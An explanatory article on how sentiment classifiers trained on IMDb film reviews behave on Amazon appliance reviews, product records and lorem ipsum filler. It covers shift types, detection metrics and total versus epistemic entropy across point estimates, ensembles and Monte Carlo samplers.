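# Testing movie-review sentiment classifiers on product reviews, metadata and filler text

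## Sentiment classifiers and what a shifted test set can measure

Sentiment classifiers sort texts by the opinion they express. A binary classifier learns from labelled examples to call a text positive or negative. Film reviews are convenient training data because reviewers also give star ratings, which can serve as labels. In use, however, a classifier trained on film reviews may receive reviews of books or dishwashers, product descriptions, or database records sent by mistake. To measure how well it performs on such texts, researchers build a shifted test set, a collection of texts from a different source than the training data. Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on five sets of other text, ranging from appliance reviews to "lorem ipsum" filler.

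### From text to probability

Liang and colleagues used an existing language model, all-mpnet-base-v2, without changing its weights. It converts each review into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the whole text. They then trained a small classifier on these embeddings. For each of the two classes, the classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant to get a raw score. With 768 weights and one constant per class, it has 1,538 adjustable numbers.

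A function called the softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. If the scores are g₊ for positive and g₋ for negative, then

P(positive) = exp(g₊) / (exp(g₊) + exp(g₋)).

Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82, while a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The two probabilities always sum to one and the classifier has no output that means "neither", so it also divides the probability between positive and negative when the input is a recipe or a serial number.

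The predicted label is the class with the larger probability. That larger probability is the maximum softmax probability, and researchers commonly use it as the classifier's confidence. With two classes it runs from 0.5, an even split, to 1. (Entropy, a related measure of uncertainty, is highest at the same even split.)

A classifier's confidence can be misleading if taken at face value. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a linear classifier on film reviews, using the average of each review's word vectors as input. The classifier mislabelled 11.9% of the test reviews, and its mean confidence on those reviews was 74%.

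If a classifier is calibrated, a user can take its probabilities literally. For example, 60% of the texts to which it gives a 0.6 probability of being positive are positive. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that anyone who accepts the positive label at 0.60 runs a 40% chance of error even when the calibration is perfect. A classifier that returned 0.5 for every review in a half-positive collection would also be calibrated, but it would be useless. The 74% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found does not prove bad calibration, because a calibrated classifier also errs on about a quarter of the texts where its confidence is 0.74. To tell the difference, one would also have to count the correct predictions at that confidence.

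Calibration also depends on the mix of texts. A classifier that is calibrated on one mix will probably not be calibrated on another, which is one reason to test on shifted data.

### The IMDb reviews

*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the dataset of film reviews, which come from IMDb. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page offers 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, plus unlabelled text. According to the dataset's README, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, negative reviews have a score of 4 out of 10 or lower, positive ones have 7 or higher, and the labelled data contain no reviews with scores in between. Half of the labelled reviews are positive and half negative. No film has more than 30 reviews, because ratings of the same film tend to agree. No film appears in both the training and the test set,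 so a classifier gains little by memorising words peculiar to one film.

The labelled data contains no lukewarm reviews, so a classifier trained on it never learns from them, and its test accuracy covers only clearly positive or negative reviews. A review with a score of 5 out of 10 is unlike anything in the labelled data, even though it comes from the same website.

### What can change between training and test

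In-domain text comes from the same source as the training data, here IMDb film reviews. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text comes from a different source. OOD text can differ from the training data in several ways, and these affect a classifier differently.

Write X for a text and Y for its label, P for the distribution in training and Q for the distribution at test time. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the chance of each label, given the text, stays put:

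P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X).

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates this with posts on two platforms. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either platform, but the platforms carry different posts. If the same words meant different things on each platform, that would be concept shift, and familiarity with the vocabulary would not help.

Under label shift the class balance changes, while positive texts still read like positive texts and negative ones like negative ones:

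P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y).

Label shift spoils calibration even though it introduces no unfamiliar kinds of text. Suppose a calibrated classifier, trained on data in which half the reviews are positive, gives a review a 0.60 probability of being positive, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a collection where 80% of reviews are positive, the prior odds are 4 to 1 instead of even. The correct odds for the same review are therefore 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, but the classifier still outputs 0.60.

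Real collections seldom fit just one of these patterns. Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that critics find either assumption insufficient on its own for common adaptation tasks. Appliance reviews differ from film reviews in vocabulary. They very likely differ in the share of positive reviews too, because Maas and colleagues assembled the IMDb data to have an even split.

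Some inputs have no correct label. A product title followed by a list of features expresses no opinion, and neither does lorem ipsum. Q(Y|X) is undefined for such text, so the definitions of covariate and label shift do not apply, and there is no accuracy or calibration to measure. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, excluded inputs meant for a different task, reasoning that users usually know what a classifier is for. Liang and colleagues included text that expresses no opinion. Both choices are defensible, but the two kinds of test set measure different things.

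### Three questions

A researcher can use a shifted test set to check whether the classifier's accuracy holds, whether its uncertainty rises, and whether its scores can be used to identify its errors or the texts that aren't movie reviews.

Checking accuracy requires labels, so it works for appliance reviews but not for filler text. Uncertainty can be checked without labels by comparing the classifier's average confidence on out-of-domain text with its average confidence on film reviews. But a few very uncertain texts can lower the average even when the classifier is as confident on all the others as it is on an ordinary film review.

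Picking out individual texts is harder, because the scores must rank them in the right order. Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguish error detection, which aims to find wrong predictions, from OOD detection, which aims to find texts from another source, whatever label the classifier gives them. These aims can conflict when the classifier labels a book review correctly, because an OOD detector should flag the review but an error detector should not.

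Arora and colleagues found that a shifted test set can barely affect a classifier's accuracy and still be partly detectable from its confidence. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on IMDb and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy on Yelp was 95.4%, a drop of 0.1 percentage points. When they used the classifier's confidence to tell Yelp reviews from IMDb reviews, the detector scored 67.1 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The two sources were easy to tell apart by other means, since a word-count model trained on examples of both scored 100. On SST-2, a set of film reviews of a different length, accuracy fell by 6.3 points to 89.2% and the confidence-based detector scored 82.6, so it detected these film reviews more easily than the business reviews.

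Their explanation divides the features of a text into semantic ones, which are associated with the label ("best", "beautifully"), and background ones, which are not ("movie", "book"). A background feature is equally likely under either label, so it cancels out of P(Y|X) and does not affect an ideal classifier's confidence. Whether the 67.1 is a failure therefore depends on the user's goal. It is a failure if the user wanted Yelp reviews flagged, but a user who wanted correct labels should expect a calibrated classifier to be highly confident on Yelp.

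### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each text a score and flags every text that scores above a threshold. The texts it should flag are called positives, even if they are negative reviews. In the formulas below, tp is the number of positives the detector flags, fp is the number of other texts it flags, and fn is the number of positives it misses. Precision is tp / (tp + fp), the share of flagged texts that are positives. Recall is tp / (tp + fn), the share of positives that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn), which is high only when both are high.

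All three depend on the threshold. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the share of non-positives that the detector flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random non-positive, and with a few texts one can work that out by hand. Take these five invented cases, with one minus the confidence as the detector score and the appliance reviews as the positives:

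| Text | Confidence | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Film review A | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Appliance review A | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Appliance review B | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Film review B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Film review C | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Two appliance reviews and three film reviews make six pairs. Each appliance review scores higher than film reviews B and C but lower than film review A, so the appliance review scores higher in four of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.67. A tie would count as half a pair. With a threshold of 0.15, the detector flags film review A and both appliance reviews, which gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80.

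Now put ten copies of each film review into the test set and change nothing else. There are 60 pairs, the appliance reviews win 40, and the AUROC is still 0.67. At the same threshold the detector now flags both appliance reviews and ten film reviews. Precision drops to 2/12 and F1 to 0.29. The detector is no worse than before; the share of positives went from 40% to about 6%. A formula in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) shows where the drop comes from. Write φ for the share of positives, r for recall and f for the share of non-positives that the detector flags:

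F1 = 2 / (2 + [f(1 − φ)/φ + 1 − r] / r).

As positives become rare, (1 − φ)/φ grows, and every false alarm rate above zero costs more.

Changing the threshold can change F1 just as much. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Liang and colleagues took a detector built on a single trained classifier and replaced its threshold of 0.5 with the one that maximised F1. F1 rose from 0.271 to 0.791, while the AUROC stayed at 0.828.

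AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be fairly good even when the confidence values are unreliable. The film-review classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained had a mean confidence of 74% on its errors but still reached an AUROC of 82% at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Halving every detector score would not change the AUROC, so a good AUROC is not evidence of calibration.

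The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision over all levels of recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive. In the five-text example, the precisions are 1/2 and 2/3, and their mean is 0.58. With ten times as many film reviews, they are 1/11 and 2/12, and the mean falls to 0.13. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes that a detector that guesses scores the share of positives, so 0.58 should be compared with 0.40, and 0.13 with 0.06.

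Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) or the area under the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both because they considered AUROC less than ideal when the base rates differ greatly. *Metrics reloaded* presents a simulation in which a detector of a rare class has an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of only 0.32. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general claim that the precision-recall area is better for rare positives. They prove that correcting any adjacent misordered pair raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises the precision-recall area more when the pair is near the top of the ranking. They argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter most.

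The builder of a shifted test set decides how many foreign texts to include, and that choice affects F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC is safer for comparing test sets with different proportions of foreign texts, though a firm that expects one foreign text in a thousand still needs to know the precision at its own threshold. AUROC also depends on which foreign texts the builder picked. If several foreign sets of equal size are pooled and compared with the same film reviews, the pooled AUROC is the mean of the separate AUROCs, so a high score on gibberish can offset a low one on product reviews.

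## How the appliance test set is built

Liang and colleagues took four of their five foreign sets from the Appliances category of Amazon Reviews 2023, a public collection of customer reviews and product data. They made the fifth from lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. An appendix to the first version of their paper, from May 2025, describes all five in one paragraph, which identifies the kinds of text they used but doesn't give enough detail to rebuild the sets exactly.

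### The Amazon records

McAuley Lab, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, collected the data in 2023. The data contain 571.54 million reviews from May 1996 to September 2023. A file from the lab assigns each product to one of 33 categories or to "Unknown".

Liang and colleagues used the two Appliances files. One has a record for each review and the other has a record for each product. Both are in JSON, a format that stores each value next to the name of its field. The sample review record in McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews 2023* is for a beauty product, but it shows what such a record looks like:

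| Field | Content | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| rating | Stars given by the customer | 5.0 |
| title | Headline of the review | "Such a lovely scent but not overpowering." |
| text | The review itself | A few sentences about a hair spray |
| images | Pictures attached to the review | None |
| asin, parent_asin | Product codes | B00YQ6X8EO for both |
| user_id | Code for the customer | A string of 28 letters and digits |
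| timestamp | Time of the review, in milliseconds since 1970 | 1588687728923, which is 5 May 2020 |

Review records also hold helpfulness votes. A product's metadata record includes its title, features, description, price and images.

Star ratings can serve as sentiment labels, so a raw review record can contain the answer. In the sample, the rating comes first, before the review text. It is unclear whether the classifier can use a "5.0", since it learned from film reviews and not from database records. Liang and colleagues report no test of this. An easy test would be to change each rating from 5.0 to 1.0, keep the rest of the record the same and measure how much the probability changes.

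They also don't give the distribution of stars in the reviews they sampled. The labelled IMDb data contain no lukewarm reviews, so the classifier might be uncertain about a three-star dishwasher review because of its mixed opinion rather than its subject. Without the star counts, a reader can't tell how much of the uncertainty on appliance reviews comes from mixed opinions.

### The five sets

The examples below are invented. The first four concern the same imaginary water filter, and the two records are shortened.

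| Set | How Liang and colleagues made it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance reviews | Extracted the review text | Fits my fridge and the water tastes fine, but it only lasted two months. |
| Metadata text | Joined the product's title to its listed features | Brightwell RF-20 Refrigerator Water Filter Reduces chlorine taste Lasts up to six months |
| Raw review records | Used the review file directly | {"rating": 3.0, "title": "OK for the price", "text": "Fits my fridge and the water tastes fine, but it only lasted two months.", "user_id": "AEXAMPLE"} |
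| Raw metadata records | Used the product file directly | {"title": "Brightwell RF-20 Refrigerator Water Filter", "price": 18.99, "features": ["Reduces chlorine taste", "Lasts up to six months"]} |
| Filler strings | Drew one to ten random words from the lorem ipsum vocabulary | dolor amet sed |

Appliance reviews are the closest of the five to the training data. They are in ordinary language, express opinions and have star ratings that could serve as labels. Liang and colleagues did not use the ratings as labels. Their abstention test instead counts every foreign text as a wrong prediction. The appliance reviews differ from the film reviews in site and period as well as subject. Maas and colleagues published the IMDb data in 2011, while the Amazon reviews come from a shop and run to 2023.

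Metadata text describes appliances but doesn't include customers' opinions. Comparing it with appliance reviews comes close to isolating the effect of opinion, though a list of features also differs in style from a paragraph of complaint.

Comparing appliance reviews with raw review records doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, because the raw record adds a headline, a rating and several codes as well as the field names and punctuation. Liang and colleagues also don't say whether the two sets contain the same reviews. If they did, one could compare each review with its own record and see how the extra material changes the classifier's output. The paper also doesn't say whether the metadata text and raw metadata records match in this way.

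Filler strings change nearly everything at once: vocabulary, language, length and meaning. High uncertainty on them could come from any of these.

Liang and colleagues write that they evaluated the classifier on "four generated out-of-domain datasets", but then list five. Five is almost certainly right, because they report separate results for five sets and each set is one fifth of the total. The "four" is probably left over from their experiment on handwritten digits, which did have four foreign sets. In the same passage, they call the IMDb film reviews "test images", which also suggests that they copied the text.

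### Turning records into text

A language model takes a string of characters as input, so someone has to decide how a record with ten fields becomes a string. Liang and colleagues say only that two of the sets "directly used" the JSON files. The simplest reading is that they passed each record to the model as stored, with its braces, quotation marks and field names. But they could also have joined the values and left the field names out. For a short invented record, the two methods give:

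- {"rating": 2.0, "title": "Leaks", "text": "Water everywhere after a week."}
- 2.0 Leaks Water everywhere after a week.

The first string has the same field names and punctuation as every other record in its set, which could make the records' embeddings similar. The second is close to an ordinary review. Results on raw records may therefore depend on a choice the appendix doesn't mention.

Smaller choices could matter too. McAuley Lab's sample record is printed with single quotation marks, as Python displays it after loading, whereas a JSON file uses double ones. Loading the data and converting each record to a string may therefore produce slightly different text from reading the file line by line. For metadata text, it is unclear what separates the title from the features, or what the text contains when a product lists no features, though it might be the title alone.

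### The embedding and the linear layer

To repeat the experiment, one also needs to know exactly how all-mpnet-base-v2 produces the 768 numbers, but the description of this step is less clear than that of the classifier's arithmetic.

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an output for each. Two common ways to get a single embedding from these outputs are to take the output at a special marker at the start of the text or to average the outputs of all the tokens. Liang and colleagues say they used the marker. They also call the results SBERT embeddings, after a family of sentence-embedding models that can work either way. The two methods give different numbers for the same text, so anyone repeating the test should check which one the code uses.

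It also matters whether the embeddings were rescaled to a common length (the magnitude of the vector, not the number of words). If one text's embedding is exactly twice another's, the gap between its positive and negative scores is also twice as large, ignoring the constants. The first text therefore gets a more confident label, although both embeddings point in the same direction. Rescaling removes this effect, but the appendix does not mention rescaling.

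It also does not give the maximum number of tokens. Models of this kind accept a limited number, and software usually cuts off the rest. This would not affect the filler strings, which have at most ten words, but it could remove the end of a long film review or of a metadata record with a long description. If a raw review record keeps the field order of the sample, any reasonable limit would leave its rating and headline intact.

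After the embedding, Liang and colleagues list "no hidden layer", then a ReLU, then a final linear layer. A ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. It normally sits between two layers, so without a hidden layer it's unclear what it acts on. The mention may be left over from their larger network, in which case the classifier is purely linear. If the ReLU acts on the embedding itself, the classifier loses every negative number before it applies its weights. We can't tell which reading is right from the parameter count, which is 1,538 either way because a ReLU has no parameters.

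The results on appliance texts come from the small classifier, which Liang and colleagues trained on all 25,000 labelled training reviews. The larger network, which has a hidden layer of 128 units and 98,690 parameters, appears in a separate IMDb experiment.

### How many texts each set has

Liang and colleagues used 100 texts per set, or 500 in all, to compare uncertainty across kinds of text. They used 5,000 per set, or 25,000 in all, for the abstention test. The larger total equals the number of IMDb test reviews.

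Averages over 100 texts are fairly rough. If the uncertainty scores within a set had a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 100 would have a standard error of 0.15/√100, or 0.015. With 5,000 texts it would be about 0.002. A gap of 0.01 between two sets could easily be due to chance with 100 texts in each, but probably not with 5,000.

Liang and colleagues ran each experiment five times, but they don't make clear whether they drew new texts each time. If they tested all five classifiers on the same 100 reviews, the repeats show how much the results depend on training, but not how much they depend on the choice of reviews. They also don't make clear how they drew the texts. In the digit experiment they took the first suitable images in the test data. If they did the same with the Amazon files, neighbouring records might share something, such as a customer or product.

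Liang and colleagues describe the filler set as 100 strings, which fits the uncertainty comparison, but the abstention test needs 5,000. They may have generated 4,900 more or used each string 50 times. If they repeated strings, the larger set would contain no more information than the original 100, because copies of a string all get the same score. Repetition would be a bigger problem if copies of the same string were used both to train and to test the abstention detector, because the detector could score well on strings it had been trained on.

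Even 5,000 newly generated strings would contain many repeats. If the vocabulary had 60 words and all lengths from one to ten words were equally likely, about 500 of the strings would be single words, and at most 60 of those could be different.

The five sets are equal in size, so appliance reviews count for a fifth of the pooled AUROC, while filler strings and raw records count for three fifths. A detector that scored 0.95 on each of the other four sets and 0.60 on appliance reviews would have a pooled AUROC of 0.88.

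### Later versions and other test sets

The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, with a rewritten abstract. In the new abstract, Liang and colleagues present confidence estimation as the practical demonstration of their method and mention deciding when to abstain as a use for it. The appliance texts are therefore more important to their case, since the IMDb part of that demonstration relies on them. Liang and colleagues also state that their code is in the supplementary material. Reading it should settle most of the questions above, including how records became strings and where the extra filler came from.

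No later study appears to have reused the five sets. Other researchers have built their own test sets for sentiment classifiers, and some document them more fully. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tests a classifier trained on SST-2, the film-review set mentioned earlier, on news articles from the AG News dataset. It lists 67,349 training texts and 7,600 news texts, with 1,900 from each of four topics. It also specifies that missing values become empty strings and that every text is cut or padded to 64 tokens. A reader would need the same kinds of details about the appliance records.

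Distributing the sets in a software library also makes a test repeatable. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) presents a library that downloads SST-2 with ready-made foreign sets. It divides these into "near" sets, which are sentiment data from domains other than film, and "far" sets, which belong to a different task. Appliance reviews would count as near. Metadata text fits better with the far sets, and raw review records are hard to place because each one contains a complete review.

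*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) uses labelled texts instead. Its foreign set has 4,750 social media posts, half positive and half negative, with neutral posts removed, so the test can measure accuracy as well as uncertainty. The paper also tests shuffled versions of the film reviews and the posts. If the shuffling is word by word, a film review keeps its vocabulary and length and loses only its order. This makes it easier to identify what changed the classifier's output than with filler strings, where the words, length and meaning all change.

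## How uncertain the classifier is on each kind of text

A classifier may give a text a probability near 0.5 because the text is ambiguous, in which case any well-trained classifier would be undecided about it. It may also do so because the training data don't determine how to classify such a text, in which case equally plausible classifiers would give it different probabilities. Liang and colleagues measured both kinds of uncertainty on the IMDb test reviews and the five foreign sets.

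### Total, aleatoric and epistemic entropy

If a classifier gives a text the probability p of being positive, the entropy of that prediction is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and has a maximum of 0.693 nats when p is 0.5. A prediction of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and one of 0.75 has 0.562.

Now take M classifiers that all fit the training data well. Write p₁ to p_M for the probabilities they give to the same text, and p̄ for the mean of those probabilities. Then

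total entropy = H(p̄)

aleatoric entropy = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M

epistemic entropy = total entropy − aleatoric entropy.

Suppose one classifier gives a text 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats. Each classifier on its own has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the aleatoric entropy, which is their average, is also 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both classifiers give 0.5, the total and aleatoric entropy are both 0.693 nats and the epistemic entropy is zero. Someone who saw only the averaged prediction couldn't tell these cases apart.

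Epistemic entropy is a form of mutual information. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters. In the example, learning which of the two disagreeing classifiers was right would cut the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325, while learning which of the two undecided ones was right would leave it unchanged. This interpretation requires a probability distribution over the parameters, so the quantity is Bayesian. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) therefore presents the formula for M classifiers as an approximation.

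Papers use different names for these uncertainty measures. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses "predictive entropy" for the average entropy of the individual classifiers, although other researchers often use that term for total entropy. It also uses "predictive variance" for the epistemic part, which is a difference between two entropies.

### The methods compared

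All the methods start from the same prior, in which each of the classifier's weights and constants has a normal distribution around zero with variance v, the prior variance. This makes large weights improbable before training. Combining the prior with the training data gives the posterior, a distribution that puts more probability on weights that explain the labels well. An ideal Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* describes two standard ways to approximate that average. One draws weights from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and the other replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and draws from that.

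The point estimate (MAP) uses only the most probable set of weights. Its epistemic entropy is zero on every text, including filler, because there is no second set of weights whose predictions could differ. Only its total entropy can indicate that a text is unfamiliar.

A deep ensemble averages several classifiers, here ten, that start from different random weights. Each training run looks for the most probable weights rather than drawing a sample from the posterior. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues show that ensembles need a small modification before they give an asymptotically unbiased approximation of the posterior. This classifier is linear with a normal prior, so it has only one most probable set of weights, and ten complete training runs would all end with the same weights. Liang and colleagues stopped training early, so the disagreement in their ensemble comes from incomplete training.

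They compared these methods with two samplers. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) starts with many random weight settings and adds the training data gradually. At each stage it copies the settings that fit the data well, drops those that fit badly and moves the remaining ones a little. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is lowest where the weights are most plausible. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path briefly, then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the path.

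Short runs of either sampler don't reach the full posterior. On handwritten digits, SMC was only 79.7% accurate using about as much compute as training the point estimate, which reached 92.3%. Liang and colleagues therefore anchored the samplers to the point estimate. They moved the centre of the prior from zero to the point estimate's weights and shrank the prior's variance from v to s × v, where s is below one half. Anchoring with s = 0.1 raised SMC's accuracy on digits to 92.2%. At s = 0 the sampler would return the point estimate, so a larger s lets the sampled classifiers differ more from it.

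Unless stated otherwise, the ensemble and both samplers below each use ten sets of weights. With a prior variance of 1, each method took between 24 and 30 passes through the training data.

### Total entropy with a prior variance of 1

Liang and colleagues report these averages, in nats:

| Text | Point estimate | Ensemble | HMC (s = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, correct label | 0.272 | 0.285 | 0.289 |
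| Film reviews, wrong label | 0.553 | 0.558 | 0.568 |
| Appliance reviews | 0.407 | 0.450 | 0.429 |
| Metadata text | 0.560 | 0.581 | 0.558 |
| Filler strings | 0.546 | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Raw review records | 0.570 | 0.619 | 0.613 |
| Raw metadata records | 0.556 | 0.603 | 0.612 |

A single prediction with an entropy of 0.272 has a confidence of 0.92. An entropy of 0.407 corresponds to a confidence of 0.86, and an entropy of 0.560 to a confidence of 0.75.

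The point estimate is more uncertain on all five foreign sets than on the film reviews it labels correctly. The increase is moderate on appliance reviews, while on the other four sets its entropy is about the same as on the film reviews it gets wrong. Average entropy is below the maximum of 0.693 on every set, so the classifier still leans towards positive or negative on many texts that express no opinion.

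The point estimate of entropy is slightly lower on filler than on metadata text, even though filler has the least meaning, because of how the embedding represents such strings. The four sets other than appliance reviews differ by at most 0.024 nats, and with 100 texts in each, their order could be due to chance. The gap of about 0.14 nats between appliance reviews and the nearest other set is much too large to be due to chance.

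Errors alone probably don't explain the higher entropy on appliance reviews. If correct and wrong predictions had the same average entropy on appliance reviews as on film reviews, 48% of the appliance predictions would have to be wrong to produce an average of 0.407. More likely, the classifier is also less confident in its correct predictions on appliance reviews, or the set contains many reviews with mixed opinions.

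The entropy gap between appliance and film reviews also depends on which film reviews are used. For the point estimate, average entropy is 0.249 nats on negative film reviews and 0.363 on positive ones. If most of the appliance reviews are positive, as Amazon reviews tend to be, the positive film reviews are the fairer comparison, and the gap is 0.044 nats rather than the 0.101 measured against all film reviews. A difference in class balance could therefore account for more than half of the apparent response to unfamiliar text.

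The ensemble and HMC mostly have higher total entropy than the point estimate, including on film reviews, so the difference in entropy between foreign text and film reviews is more useful for picking out foreign text. Between appliance reviews and correctly labelled film reviews, this difference is 0.135 nats for the point estimate, 0.140 for HMC and 0.165 for the ensemble. HMC's difference is smaller than the point estimate's on metadata text and filler, but 0.02 to 0.04 nats larger on the raw records.

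### Where plausible classifiers disagree

The next table shows epistemic entropy for the same prior variance. The point estimate would have zero in every row.

| Text | Ensemble | HMC (s = 0.35) | HMC (s = 0.1) | SMC (s = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, correct label | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Film reviews, wrong label | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Appliance reviews | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
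| Metadata text | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| Filler strings | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| Raw review records | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.002 |
| Raw metadata records | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.043 | 0.003 |

An epistemic entropy of 0.045 nats indicates noticeable disagreement between classifiers. For example, the epistemic entropy is 0.043 nats when two classifiers choose the same label but one gives it a probability of 0.94 and the other 0.73.

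HMC with s = 0.35 has higher epistemic entropy than the ensemble, but the ensemble separates film reviews from other text more sharply. The ensemble's epistemic entropy averages 0.045 on appliance reviews and 0.007 on film reviews it misclassifies, a ratio of about six. For HMC the averages are 0.054 and 0.035, a ratio of about 1.5. On these averages, the ensemble might be the better choice for detecting text that isn't a film review. HMC might suit a user who also wants warnings about errors, since its sampled classifiers disagree noticeably on the film reviews they get wrong.

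For both methods, most of the uncertainty on foreign text is aleatoric. On filler, HMC has a total entropy of 0.556 and an epistemic entropy of 0.069, so about 88% of the total is aleatoric. Liang and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and compare it to people disagreeing about the label of a handwritten digit. That description doesn't fit filler strings, which have no correct label. The aleatoric entropy on such text reflects only that the individual classifiers give middling probabilities. A user who looked only at the epistemic part would miss most of the increase in entropy over film reviews.

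### A tighter prior

Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prior variance of 0.025, a value that earlier researchers had found best for HMC by cross-validation. It turned out to be a poor choice here. The accuracy of the point estimate on film reviews fell from 88.0% to 84.5%, and that of HMC from 88.8% to 86.7%. The entropies changed much more:

| Text | Total, point estimate | Epistemic, ensemble | Epistemic, HMC (s = 0.1) |
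|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, correct label | 0.480 | 0.00010 | 0.00024 |
| Film reviews, wrong label | 0.631 | 0.00014 | 0.00036 |
| Appliance reviews | 0.581 | 0.00005 | 0.00046 |
| Metadata text | 0.612 | 0.00005 | 0.00046 |
| Filler strings | 0.589 | 0.00005 | 0.00043 |
| Raw review records | 0.671 | 0.00006 | 0.00051 |
| Raw metadata records | 0.666 | 0.00006 | 0.00054 |

A tighter prior pulls the weights towards zero, which narrows the gap between the positive and negative scores and moves every probability closer to 0.5. The point estimate is therefore more uncertain on all kinds of text, including film reviews. Its total entropy rises from 0.407 to 0.581 nats on appliance reviews, but it rises even more on correctly labelled film reviews, and the difference between the two shrinks from 0.135 to 0.101. The rise on appliance reviews therefore doesn't show more caution about unfamiliar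 text in particular. With the tighter prior, total entropy on appliance reviews is only about 0.01 nats higher than on positive film reviews, which average 0.572, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

Epistemic entropy falls almost to zero. On appliance reviews, the ensemble's value is 0.00005 nats, the same as for two classifiers whose probabilities are near 0.73 and differ by just under one percentage point. The values for HMC are larger but still below 0.001 nats. This is partly because the anchored prior kept the samplers close to the point estimate. With s = 0.1 and v = 0.025, it gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.05 around that estimate, compared with 0.59 for s = 0.35 and v = 1.

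The ensemble's members also disagree about half as much on each of the five foreign sets as on the film reviews they label correctly, when they should disagree more. A detector that flagged texts with high epistemic entropy would therefore tend to flag film reviews and miss appliance reviews and filler. HMC's epistemic entropy follows the expected order and is about twice as high on appliance reviews as on correctly labelled film reviews.

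### Do ensembles underestimate epistemic entropy?

Liang and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles systematically underestimate epistemic entropy compared with the samplers at the same ensemble size. Their results with the tighter prior agree, since the ensemble has less epistemic entropy than either sampler on all five foreign sets. On appliance reviews, HMC has nine times as much as the ensemble.

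With a prior variance of 1, however, the ensemble has higher epistemic entropy than the samplers in 21 of 30 comparisons. These cover both samplers, each run with s at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, on the five foreign sets.

Fifteen of those 21 come from SMC, which is a weak baseline with only ten sets of weights. When Liang and colleagues combined eight SMC runs, for 80 sets of weights, its epistemic entropy on appliance reviews rose from 0.002 to 0.038. The ensemble's entropy was almost unchanged, at 0.044, after the same increase in size. A single SMC run probably ends up with ten near-copies of the same classifier, because the sampler copies good settings at each stage and then has little time to move them apart.

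HMC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't copy settings. Its epistemic entropy is higher than the ensemble's on all five foreign sets at s = 0.35 and lower on all five at s = 0.1. At s = 0.25, it is lower on raw review records, practically tied on appliance reviews and higher on the other three. Whether the ensemble's value is too low or too high therefore depends on s, which the researcher chooses.

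A second set of results in the same paper makes it harder to compare the ensemble with HMC. It lists the same prior variance and point-estimate results, but gives the ensemble an epistemic entropy of 0.022 instead of 0.045 on appliance reviews, and values about half as large on the other foreign sets. With these lower figures, the ensemble is below HMC in every comparison. Liang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

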